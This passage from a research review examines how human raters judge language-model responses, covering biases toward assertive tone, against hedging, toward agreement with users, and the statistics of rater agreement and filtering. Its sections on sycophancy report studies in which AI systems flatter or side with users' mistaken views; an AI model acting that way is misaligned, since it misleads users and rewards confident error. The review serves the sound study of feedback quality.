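The researchers also included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of a response and, if they dislike it, see errors in it.

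### Changing the tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the responses with instructions that the crowdworkers never saw. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. The other two were to use simple words, as if for a child, and to use the technical language of an expert. Five language models wrote 1,500 responses in these four styles and with no style instruction. Style ratings from a separate group of crowdworkers confirmed that the instructions had worked.

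Crowdworkers then marked the errors. Because an instruction might also change how many errors a model made, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| How the model was told to write | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
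| Assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| In simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| In complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did in every tone. They reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The two groups also ranked the three tones in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the fewest errors in assertive responses and the researchers finding the most.

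The effect of tone on crowdworkers is better established than the ranking by true accuracy. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on roughly 50 to 60 responses, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers could also see the tone of each response and expected it to matter, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' percentages are based on two or three hundred responses each. Crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, so tone affected their judgments even if it made no difference to accuracy.

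However, the instructions also changed what the responses said, so the crowdworkers were judging different content in each tone. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model's ordinary response was a recipe that wrongly described sloes as prune plums. Its assertive response was a different recipe, and its cautious response explained how to make regular gin. The researchers also noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. Some of the errors in the assertive responses may simply have been harder to spot.

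Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time for it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article, and look for seven kinds of error in each response.

The researchers' method of combining marks probably lowered the crowdworkers' count further. In the first experiment, they took the majority verdict of four crowdworkers and averaged any ties, and the second had a similar setup. If four people each independently catch 20% of errors, this method records only about 10% of them, and if each catches 40%, it records about 35%. Voting therefore hides errors that only one careful rater notices, and it exaggerates the effect of anything that makes errors harder to notice, including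 tone.

An assertive tone may also have affected how well crowdworkers noticed repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. For ordinary responses, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Spotting a repeated point takes careful reading but no outside knowledge, so a lack of expertise can't explain the gap for assertive responses. However, 10.5% is only about six responses.

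Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex responses than in the simple ones, so a rater might have been right to trust technical language more.

Responses rated more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence for an effect of tone than it looks, because the form asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good response is usually more persuasive than a bad one.

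### Hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar effect in four preference datasets by searching the texts for expressions of certainty and doubt. Texts with expressions of doubt won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty. But plain texts also beat texts with expressions of certainty, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without being impressed by added certainty. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of these choices may not have come from people.

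These counts can't show that raters were wrong to reject hedged texts. In the researchers' own test of language models, answers that expressed doubt were correct much less often than those that expressed certainty, and the same may have been true in the preference data.

They removed this problem with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. The 25 players saw each question with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. Since they saw no answer, only the wording could have influenced them. Players relied on the reply almost 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on it almost 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", so a system can sound confident just by not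 expressing doubt.

People who judge answers to their own questions also dislike admissions of ignorance. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two language models a question and choose the better response. They had GPT-4-Turbo score each response on properties such as politeness and clarity, and used a regression to estimate how much each property affected the votes. Admitting limits was among the three least favored properties in all nine groups of questions in their main results. Responses that admit limits often give no help, so people who ask for help may reasonably reject them.

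Li and colleagues also estimated that, other things equal, people chose the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo chose it 76% of the time. They conclude that people are less sensitive to errors. But GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, so the comparison favors it.

### One feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature of a response at a time and keep the rest the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

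The study used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions and never saw the original. Rewriting tends to change more than the intended feature, so comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed those other changes with the effect of the feature. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, with ties allowed, and explained their choices in writing.

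The human majority preferred the longer, padded version in only 33.7% of pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the majority chose the version with more of it in 20.9% of pairs, while reward models scored that version higher in 47.5%, close to an even split.

The result for length seems to conflict with the peer-review trial, possibly because these crowdworkers saw the short and long versions side by side. Having to explain their choices may also have made them read more carefully. Their dislike of padding was not strong. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree on 25%, but the raters could also call a tie, which lowers their figure.

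The rewriting also didn't isolate each feature perfectly. In one example, the short version says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone, but it also uses phrases like "muscular fortification". A rater who rejected it might have been objecting to the jargon rather than the length.

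Reward models preferred the version with more list structure in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. This was a sensible preference if the lists were easier to read, which they may have been. The study did not test whether people understood or checked the text better when it was in lists.

When a question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The researchers rated the vague answers themselves, because the questions were about language-processing research, and liked them much less than the models did. They had designed those answers to be worse, so they may have recognized them more easily than an ordinary rater would.

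Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when the researchers added it to an otherwise similar answer. Jargon may go with knowledge of the subject in ordinary data, and raters may have been rewarding that knowledge.

### Agreement with the reader

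People can also approve of an answer because it tells them they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy when the situation calls for disagreement or criticism. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people would prefer a persuasive sycophantic response to a truthful one. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write two responses to each, one that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. The workers tended to prefer the truthful response, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

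The researchers made the test harder by generating 4,096 versions of each false response and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. But the test was also easier in one way, because each false response agreed with someone else's misconception, so the crowdworkers had less reason to find it flattering.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which response people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

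Users often have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them, since some of what they say is true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model label the claims in users' messages with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, then score how far each response endorsed them. In the Anthropic dataset, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

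Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both the Anthropic dataset and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, which may explain why they favored unwarranted agreement so much more. However, the datasets also differ in their questions and responses, and the groups of invalid claims may be small. Li and colleagues similarly found that when a question expressed an opinion, Chatbot Arena voters favored support for that opinion more than any other property.

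Experiments in which people talk to a system suggest that they reward agreement, up to a point. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. People rated a sycophantic system's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic system's, and trusted the sycophantic system more.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one given no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In another, 198 people each used one version to get comments on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the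 other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

But that model was already quite agreeable. In a separate test, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest liking for praise. The low ratings for the accuracy-first version don't show that people preferred false statements, because reasonable people disagree about a four-day week.

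*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives further evidence that too much praise can lower ratings. People read responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, all about conflicts at work and in private life. They rated neutral or supportive responses higher in quality than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the responses became sycophantic.

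### Slow answers

The wait before an answer can also affect how people rate it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use an AI assistant for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. The assistant began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, people rated its replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance or trustworthiness.

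Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the system was thinking. Others blamed a poor connection or found the wait frustrating.

In NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, a summary of the study, Tan says that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful. The experiment didn't quite test this, because participants chatted freely and so received different replies, though all from the same model. Tan and colleagues also tested seven ratings without correcting for the number of tests. With a correction, the result for thoughtfulness would have been borderline and the result for usefulness would not have been significant.

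They also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. Since 20% is 0.4 seconds in the fastest group but four seconds in the slowest, these exclusions probably removed more people with slow connections from the fastest group. Delay could affect ratings when raters chat with a live system, but not when they compare texts that researchers have generated in advance and show together.

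### When clarity and confidence are real merits

Clarity and confidence can be real merits as well as cues. A clear answer is easier to use and to check, and a confident tone helps if the source uses it only when it is right. Zhou and colleagues showed the value of such a tone with a longer version of their trivia game. In it, 25 new players saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether their decision was right. Confident wording always came with a right answer and doubtful wording with a wrong one. The players made the right decision 97% of the time, although few could have known the capitals in the questions.

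For another group, five of the answers in the first 20 rounds were confident but wrong. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the last 30, although tone was a reliable guide again by then. A group that saw five correct answers given in a doubtful tone did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. People can learn to use tone well, but a few confident mistakes can make it less useful to them long afterward.

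A preference for confident answers therefore doesn't by itself show that raters are making a mistake. It helps to ask them a question to which style is irrelevant. Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response contained a factual error, and liking assertive writing is no reason to answer that differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked which response people preferred, so their results can't show whether lists made anyone overlook a mistake.

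A stronger design varies tone and correctness separately, so that right and wrong answers each appear in both confident and hedged wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes tests of this kind on reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. The models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, although the hedge would have warned the reader.

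The trivia game comes closest to a human version of this test, because its groups together saw all four combinations. But the players learned after every round whether the answer was right, which raters in human-feedback studies rarely do.

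## How far raters agree, and what disagreement means

In some of the best-known human-feedback studies, agreement rates run from 38% to 77%. Part of that spread comes from the task, because two people are less likely to pick the same text out of four than out of two.

### Agreement rates on one scale

Ziegler and colleagues' raters chose the best of four summaries and, in another task, the happiest of four continuations of a passage from a book. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected judgments on a much broader range of tasks from about 40 contractors, then hired a second group who had supplied no training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared crowdworkers' choices between two replies with the researchers' own.

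In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study in which 468 crowdworkers scored 900 replies from AI assistants. The scores measured how well each reply supported the user's control over their own decisions, for example by asking a clarifying question.

| Study | Task | Options | Raters compared | Published figure | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
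| Ziegler and colleagues | Happiest continuation | 4 | Raters with each other | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | | Researchers with raters | 44% | 0.25 |
| | | | Researchers with each other | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best summary of a Reddit post | 4 | Raters with each other | 46% | 0.28 |
| | | | Researchers with raters | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | | Researchers with each other | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary of a Reddit post | 2 | Raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
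| | | | Researchers with raters | 77% | 0.54 |
| | | | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better response to an instruction | 2 | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | | | Separate group of raters | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Better reply from an assistant | 2 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| de Langis and colleagues | More helpful reply | 2 | Three crowdworkers per pair | alpha 0.25 | 0.25 |
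| Sturgeon and colleagues | Support for the user's control | Score | One crowdworker with the mean of the others | alpha 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last column shows agreement after correcting for chance agreement, which is 25% with four equally common options and 50% with two. The corrected figures for Ouyang and colleagues assume that the published rates exclude ties. Alpha already corrects for chance.

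After the correction, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in the 2019 and 2020 summary studies (0.48 and 0.46), though the uncorrected figures were 61% and 73%. The improvement was among the hired raters, whose agreement with one another on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Stiennon and colleagues had put a lot of work into training the 2020 raters. Those raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the standard errors were two and four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

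The correction for chance is only approximate, because four texts are more likely than two to include a near tie for best, which also makes raters less likely to agree.

An alpha of 0.25 corresponds to about 62.5% agreement when raters choose between two equally common options. De Langis and colleagues took their pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset, so two different groups of raters had nearly the same low level of agreement. The new raters chose the same reply as the original rater 59% of the time.

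The 0.32 from Sturgeon and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 0.25, because it compares one rater with the average of about four others, and an average is steadier than one person's ratings. Two individual raters would have reached only 0.20 to 0.25, by a rough estimate that assumes independent errors.

The way researchers present agreement can also make it look high. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters gave each item one of four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, more than six times the 6.25% expected from guessing. Yet any two raters agreed on only about 57% of items. Corrected for chance, that is 0.42, or less if some labels were more common than others.

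In a more extreme case, raters in *PairPref* (2026) agreed 97.75% of the time on one question, but they approved nearly everything, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. Guides such as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommend accounting for how common each label is.

### A conflict in the 2019 figures

Ziegler and colleagues report two figures inconsistently. In the main text, they give 38% for happy continuations and 46% for summaries as the agreement between researchers and raters, but in an appendix table they give the same numbers as the agreement of raters with each other. The table above follows the appendix, which lists all the comparisons with their margins of error. Ziegler and colleagues could easily have copied the wrong row into the main text.

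If the appendix is right, the summary raters may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. If everyone was looking for the same best answer and made independent mistakes, the corrected agreement between researchers and raters should equal the square root of the product of the corrected agreement within each group. For happy continuations, this predicts 47% agreement before correction, close to the 44% in the appendix. For summaries, it predicts 53%, but the appendix reports 38%, with a margin of five points.

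Raters would produce this pattern if they looked for copied sentences, the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected. They would agree with each other about which summary to pick, but not with researchers who read for the main point. The evidence is thin because it rests on two researchers' labels for 100 items per task, and it disappears if the main text is right.

### From agreement to accuracy

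Suppose one of two replies really is better, and two raters each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75.5% of the time. Raters in the 2020 summary study agreed 72% of the time, which implies that each was right 83% of the time. Raters can therefore judge fairly well even when their agreement is low.

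The formula also gives 63% agreement when p = 0.245. Raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right, so researchers have to assume that raters do better than guessing.

The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues report is also harder to interpret because it compares crowdworkers with researchers, who may be more accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, crowdworkers who were right 66% of the time would agree with them at about this rate.

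For clips, we can instead estimate agreement from known mistake rates. Two contractors who made independent mistakes at the 5% to 10% rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed in Atari would agree on 82% to 90% of pairs, or 0.64 to 0.81 after correction for chance. These estimates are higher than any figure in the table for text, but they are not measured agreement rates. The contractors' shared ideas about good play in Pong and Breakout would have raised their actual agreement further.

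These calculations fail when raters rely on the same cue. Suppose two raters both follow a confident tone in 26% of pairs and guess in the other 74%. They agree on every pair where they follow the tone and on half of the rest, so they again agree on 63% of pairs overall. If the confident reply is better in half of the pairs where they follow the tone, each rater is right 50% of the time overall. If it is always worse, each is right 37% of the time.

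Agreement limits how accurate raters can be. If one reply in each pair is better, then exactly one of two raters who disagree is right. At 63% agreement, they disagree on 37% of pairs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 81.5%, even if they are right every time they agree. It could be as low as 18.5% if they are always wrong when they agree.

### Careless raters and close pairs

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, the two replies were too close in quality, the question was too vague, or they want different things from a reply. Using more raters per pair will reduce the effect of carelessness, but averaging people's tastes may produce a verdict that suits few of them.

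Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's answers varied within a theme and compared this with a random baseline for the same rater. Most raters varied less than their baseline. Inconsistency increased gradually from one rater to the next, so the rest did not form a separate group of careless raters whom researchers could remove to reduce disagreement. Any cutoff between good and bad raters would be somewhat arbitrary.

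Sturgeon and colleagues found some evidence of error by individual raters. OpenAI's o3 model, scoring the same replies, agreed more closely with the crowd's average (alpha 0.58) than a typical person did (0.32). The researchers read the cases where people and the model disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They suggest that crowdworkers may have had too little knowledge or spent too little time. But the researchers had chosen the model as their judge, and they do not say that they read the cases blind.

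In the 2020 summary study, much of the disagreement depended on which two summaries raters were comparing. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained system. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. But the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest.

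*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect for experts judging long answers. The experts agreed less when comparing six systems, several of them close in quality, than when comparing three that were clearly good, middling and poor. An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs of answers as well as the raters, and researchers can raise it by choosing easier pairs.

When the researchers in the summary study discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Perhaps one had often missed something the other could point out. But colleagues can also talk each other into agreeing, so the figure doesn't show that 95% of the comparisons had a clear answer.

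### Questions that combine several qualities

Careful people can also disagree because they weigh faults differently, as with the summaries of the wedding-dress post. Ziegler and colleagues themselves found it hard to make such choices consistently. Careless raters were also harder to detect because honest raters disagreed so often on these choices.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 61.65% on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two people can agree on which reply is safer and which is more helpful, yet choose different replies because they weigh safety differently.

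*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a small scale. Two of its researchers judged explanations of why a text was implicitly misogynistic. Their corrected agreement on whether the explanations were faithful was between 0.42 and 0.71, depending on the language and the version. Their agreement on which explanation was best overall was only 0.29 for Italian and 0.33 for English. The same two people made all these judgments, so a difference in skill between raters can't explain the drop.

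### Different tastes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreement between raters reflects their preferences rather than errors. They studied two datasets of paired responses: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement corrected for chance, with partial credit for near matches, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

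The researchers read 100 pairs that had divided raters from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. To check whether they could apply the list consistently, three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their corrected agreement was just under 0.6. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes. The most common causes are below.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
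|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| How to format the response | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Careful raters can prefer different responses when both are reasonable readings of the request. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

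These examples are convincing, but the percentages are less so. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a plausible reason for a disagreement, even if a rater pressed the wrong button. Up to a quarter of the pairs that divided raters also contained errors, which some raters may have missed.

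The number of divided pairs is also not enough to tell whether raters' tastes differ. If four raters with identical tastes each made an independent mistake 12% of the time, at least one would still disagree with the others on about 40% of pairs.

A better way to tell differences in taste from carelessness would be to have the same people judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. Raters who disagree because their tastes differ should repeat their earlier choices, while careless raters should often contradict themselves.

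Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected labels for the same dataset several times under different conditions to separate the effects of the items, the raters and the form of the task. In one condition, people rated each response on its own. According to de Langis and colleagues, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that ratings and preferences were about equally reliable. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. For text, switching between ratings and preferences may do little to reduce disagreement.

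### Trained people who agree and may be wrong

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, studied people who sorted messages into categories instead of choosing between replies. Three trained coders labeled 2,560 messages from a platform where teachers use AI, using 72 possible labels such as "Unit Planning". The coders had first done three rounds of practice, discussed difficult cases and agreed on common rules. Five language models labeled the same messages. An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing their source.

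Liu and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that two sources shared by the number that either had used. The coders averaged 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the models. When the expert chose between a coder's labels and a model's, she or he picked the coder's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. That difference could easily be chance, even though lower agreement would normally count against the models.

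On some labels, the coders agreed fairly well, but the expert still preferred the models' labels. For example, the coders' agreement on a label for English language skills was 0.48. When only one of the two sets included this label, the expert preferred the set that had it 61% of the time if a model had added it, but only 30% if a coder had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow an idea of when the label applied. The coders' practice sessions may have contributed, since discussing hard cases can lead everyone to adopt one person's narrow reading.

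The study had only one expert, and another might have sided with the coders. A typical label had only about 18 contested comparisons. Because the expert chose between whole sets of labels, some choices may have depended on other labels in the set. The evidence about any one label is therefore weak, but it is still a reason to check trained raters against someone who did not help set their rules.

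### Filtering by agreement

Researchers sometimes try to improve their data by keeping only the pairs on which raters agree. This works well if the raters' mistakes are independent. For example, two such raters who are each right 75.5% of the time will agree on 63% of pairs and be right on about 90% of those.

When raters share a cue, the same filter can make the data worse. In the earlier example, raters followed a confident tone in 26% of pairs and guessed in the rest. After filtering, the pairs they decided by tone make up 41% of the data. If the confident reply is better only half the time, accuracy stays at 50%, but tone predicts the raters' choices more strongly.

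Filtering can also hide differences in taste. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study the disagreement. Removing raters for low agreement has a similar effect. If most raters like detailed answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones will agree with them less often and may look careless.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their training data generally made their reward model less accurate. For each rater, they estimated a level of confidence above which the rater's choices would agree with the researchers' 80% of the time, then tried training only on choices above it. The less confident choices were less useful, but including them still helped. Dropping the raters with poorer agreement did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had already fired the weakest raters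 and few bad ones were left. Accuracy presumably meant how well the reward model predicted raters' choices. If so, the test couldn't show whether filtering had removed errors that the raters shared.

Companies also use agreement to screen raters while they work. For Ziegler and colleagues, the data company Scale AI gave the task to a few trusted raters and saved the items several of them agreed on. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did poorly on them. This can catch people who answer at random, but if the trusted raters had been looking for copied sentences, freelancers who did the same would have passed. An earlier version of the task, which asked for ratings from 1 to 10, was easier to cheat because a rater could get past the filter with a simple strategy if most scores were 7 or 8.

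Bai and colleagues evaluated crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI system were, and did not filter them by agreement. Their theory was that people who write well also judge replies well. These crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less often than the raters in the summary study did. The tasks and the training also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that screening for agreement would have produced better judgments.

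## Experts and crowdworkers

Researchers who distrust crowdworkers' judgments can hire experts instead, but studies define "expert" differently. In MultiPref, a dataset on which raters often disagreed, experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) also accepted undergraduate degrees and recruited people aged 22 to 32 on Prolific, a platform that also supplies crowdworkers. The recruits marked the errors in a trial set of ten questions, and the researchers chose three people per field based on the results.

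Experts usually know more about the subject than crowdworkers do. They may also have more training on the task, spend longer on each item, and be better paid or more interested in the work. So if experts judge better, their knowledge may not be the reason. This matters because researchers can train crowdworkers, slow them down or pay them more, but can't easily teach them medicine or law.

### Training people without special knowledge

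Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through a freelancing site and two labeling companies. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, 57% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and 14% had only a high school degree. The raters didn't need specialist knowledge because the researchers used posts from Reddit forums that the general public can understand.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and wrote instructions for later raters. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some of their choices, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

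Training continued during the real work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and show them to raters. Raters discussed hard cases in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. The researchers paid by the hour, so raters didn't earn more by rushing.

Raters' standards can drift during a long project. To detect this, the researchers included in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an early system, and checked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant.

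Training was probably not the only reason these raters agreed with the researchers so often. Dropping people who disagree with the researchers raises average agreement even if nobody learns anything, and hourly pay may have encouraged the raters to work carefully. The study did not test these influences separately.

Synced (2021), an AI news site, describes an experiment in which none of three kinds of training significantly improved crowdworkers' ability to tell machine-written text from human writing. However, recognizing who wrote a text is a different skill from judging how good it is, and the text may not contain enough clues about its author.

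Successful training shows only that raters have learned the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they checked raters' choices against their own. If the researchers had undervalued something, such as how worried the writer of a post sounded, training would have taught raters to undervalue it too, and agreement between the two groups would still have risen.

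Part of the standard was also unwritten. The instructions said there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to make these trade-offs from practice and feedback, so an outsider couldn't check the trade-offs by reading the instructions. One independent test would be to ask the people who wrote the posts which summary best conveyed what they meant.

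Raters judging medical advice could be trained as well as those judging Reddit summaries and still all agree on something false. This risk is limited for the summaries because anyone can check them against the post.

### Teachers, crowdworkers and time

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked English teachers and crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate stories of up to 150 words. Reddit users wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2 wrote others from the same 200 prompts. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

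The researchers expected human-written stories to score higher than machine-written ones, and the teachers did rate them higher. Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar average scores, even when the researchers accepted only workers with good records from English-speaking countries.

The teachers knew more about writing, but they also took more time. On average, about 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Amazon's records overstated the time spent, because workers accept several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. One worker had a recorded average of six minutes per story, but the gaps between that person's submissions averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. *STORIUM* (2020), which also used Mechanical Turk to rate stories, found a similarly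 misleading recorded average of ten minutes.

In one batch of human-written stories, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Crowdworkers therefore probably seemed unskilled partly because some of them hadn't read the stories properly.

The crowdworkers had little reason to slow down, because they were paid $0.20 per story. That is $18 an hour at 40 seconds a story, but only $8 an hour at 90 seconds. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers did a similar task for $0.70 per story. They reported needing at most 90 seconds per story, so they earned at least $28 an hour. Both groups could earn more by rushing, but a crowdworker who took care would have earned very little.

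When Karpinska and colleagues tightened the entry requirements to at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more, 35% of the ratings still came from people who worked too fast. Employers on the platform rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%.

The results also depended on which workers took the job. When the researchers ran the same task on three days with different workers, chance-corrected agreement on grammar was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18. Comparing the teachers with only one day's crowdworkers could have overstated or understated the gap.

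When crowdworkers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, they scored the human stories significantly higher, even though they had received no training and their pay per story had fallen slightly, to $0.175. They must have been able to see some difference in quality all along, but had nothing to compare each story with. The gap between teachers and crowdworkers may therefore be smaller in pairwise comparisons than when people rate one story at a time.

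The teachers also had difficulties. They spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on human ones and agreed less about them. In the 2023 study, three teachers as a group showed no clear preference for the grammar of human stories, although two of them individually scored it higher.

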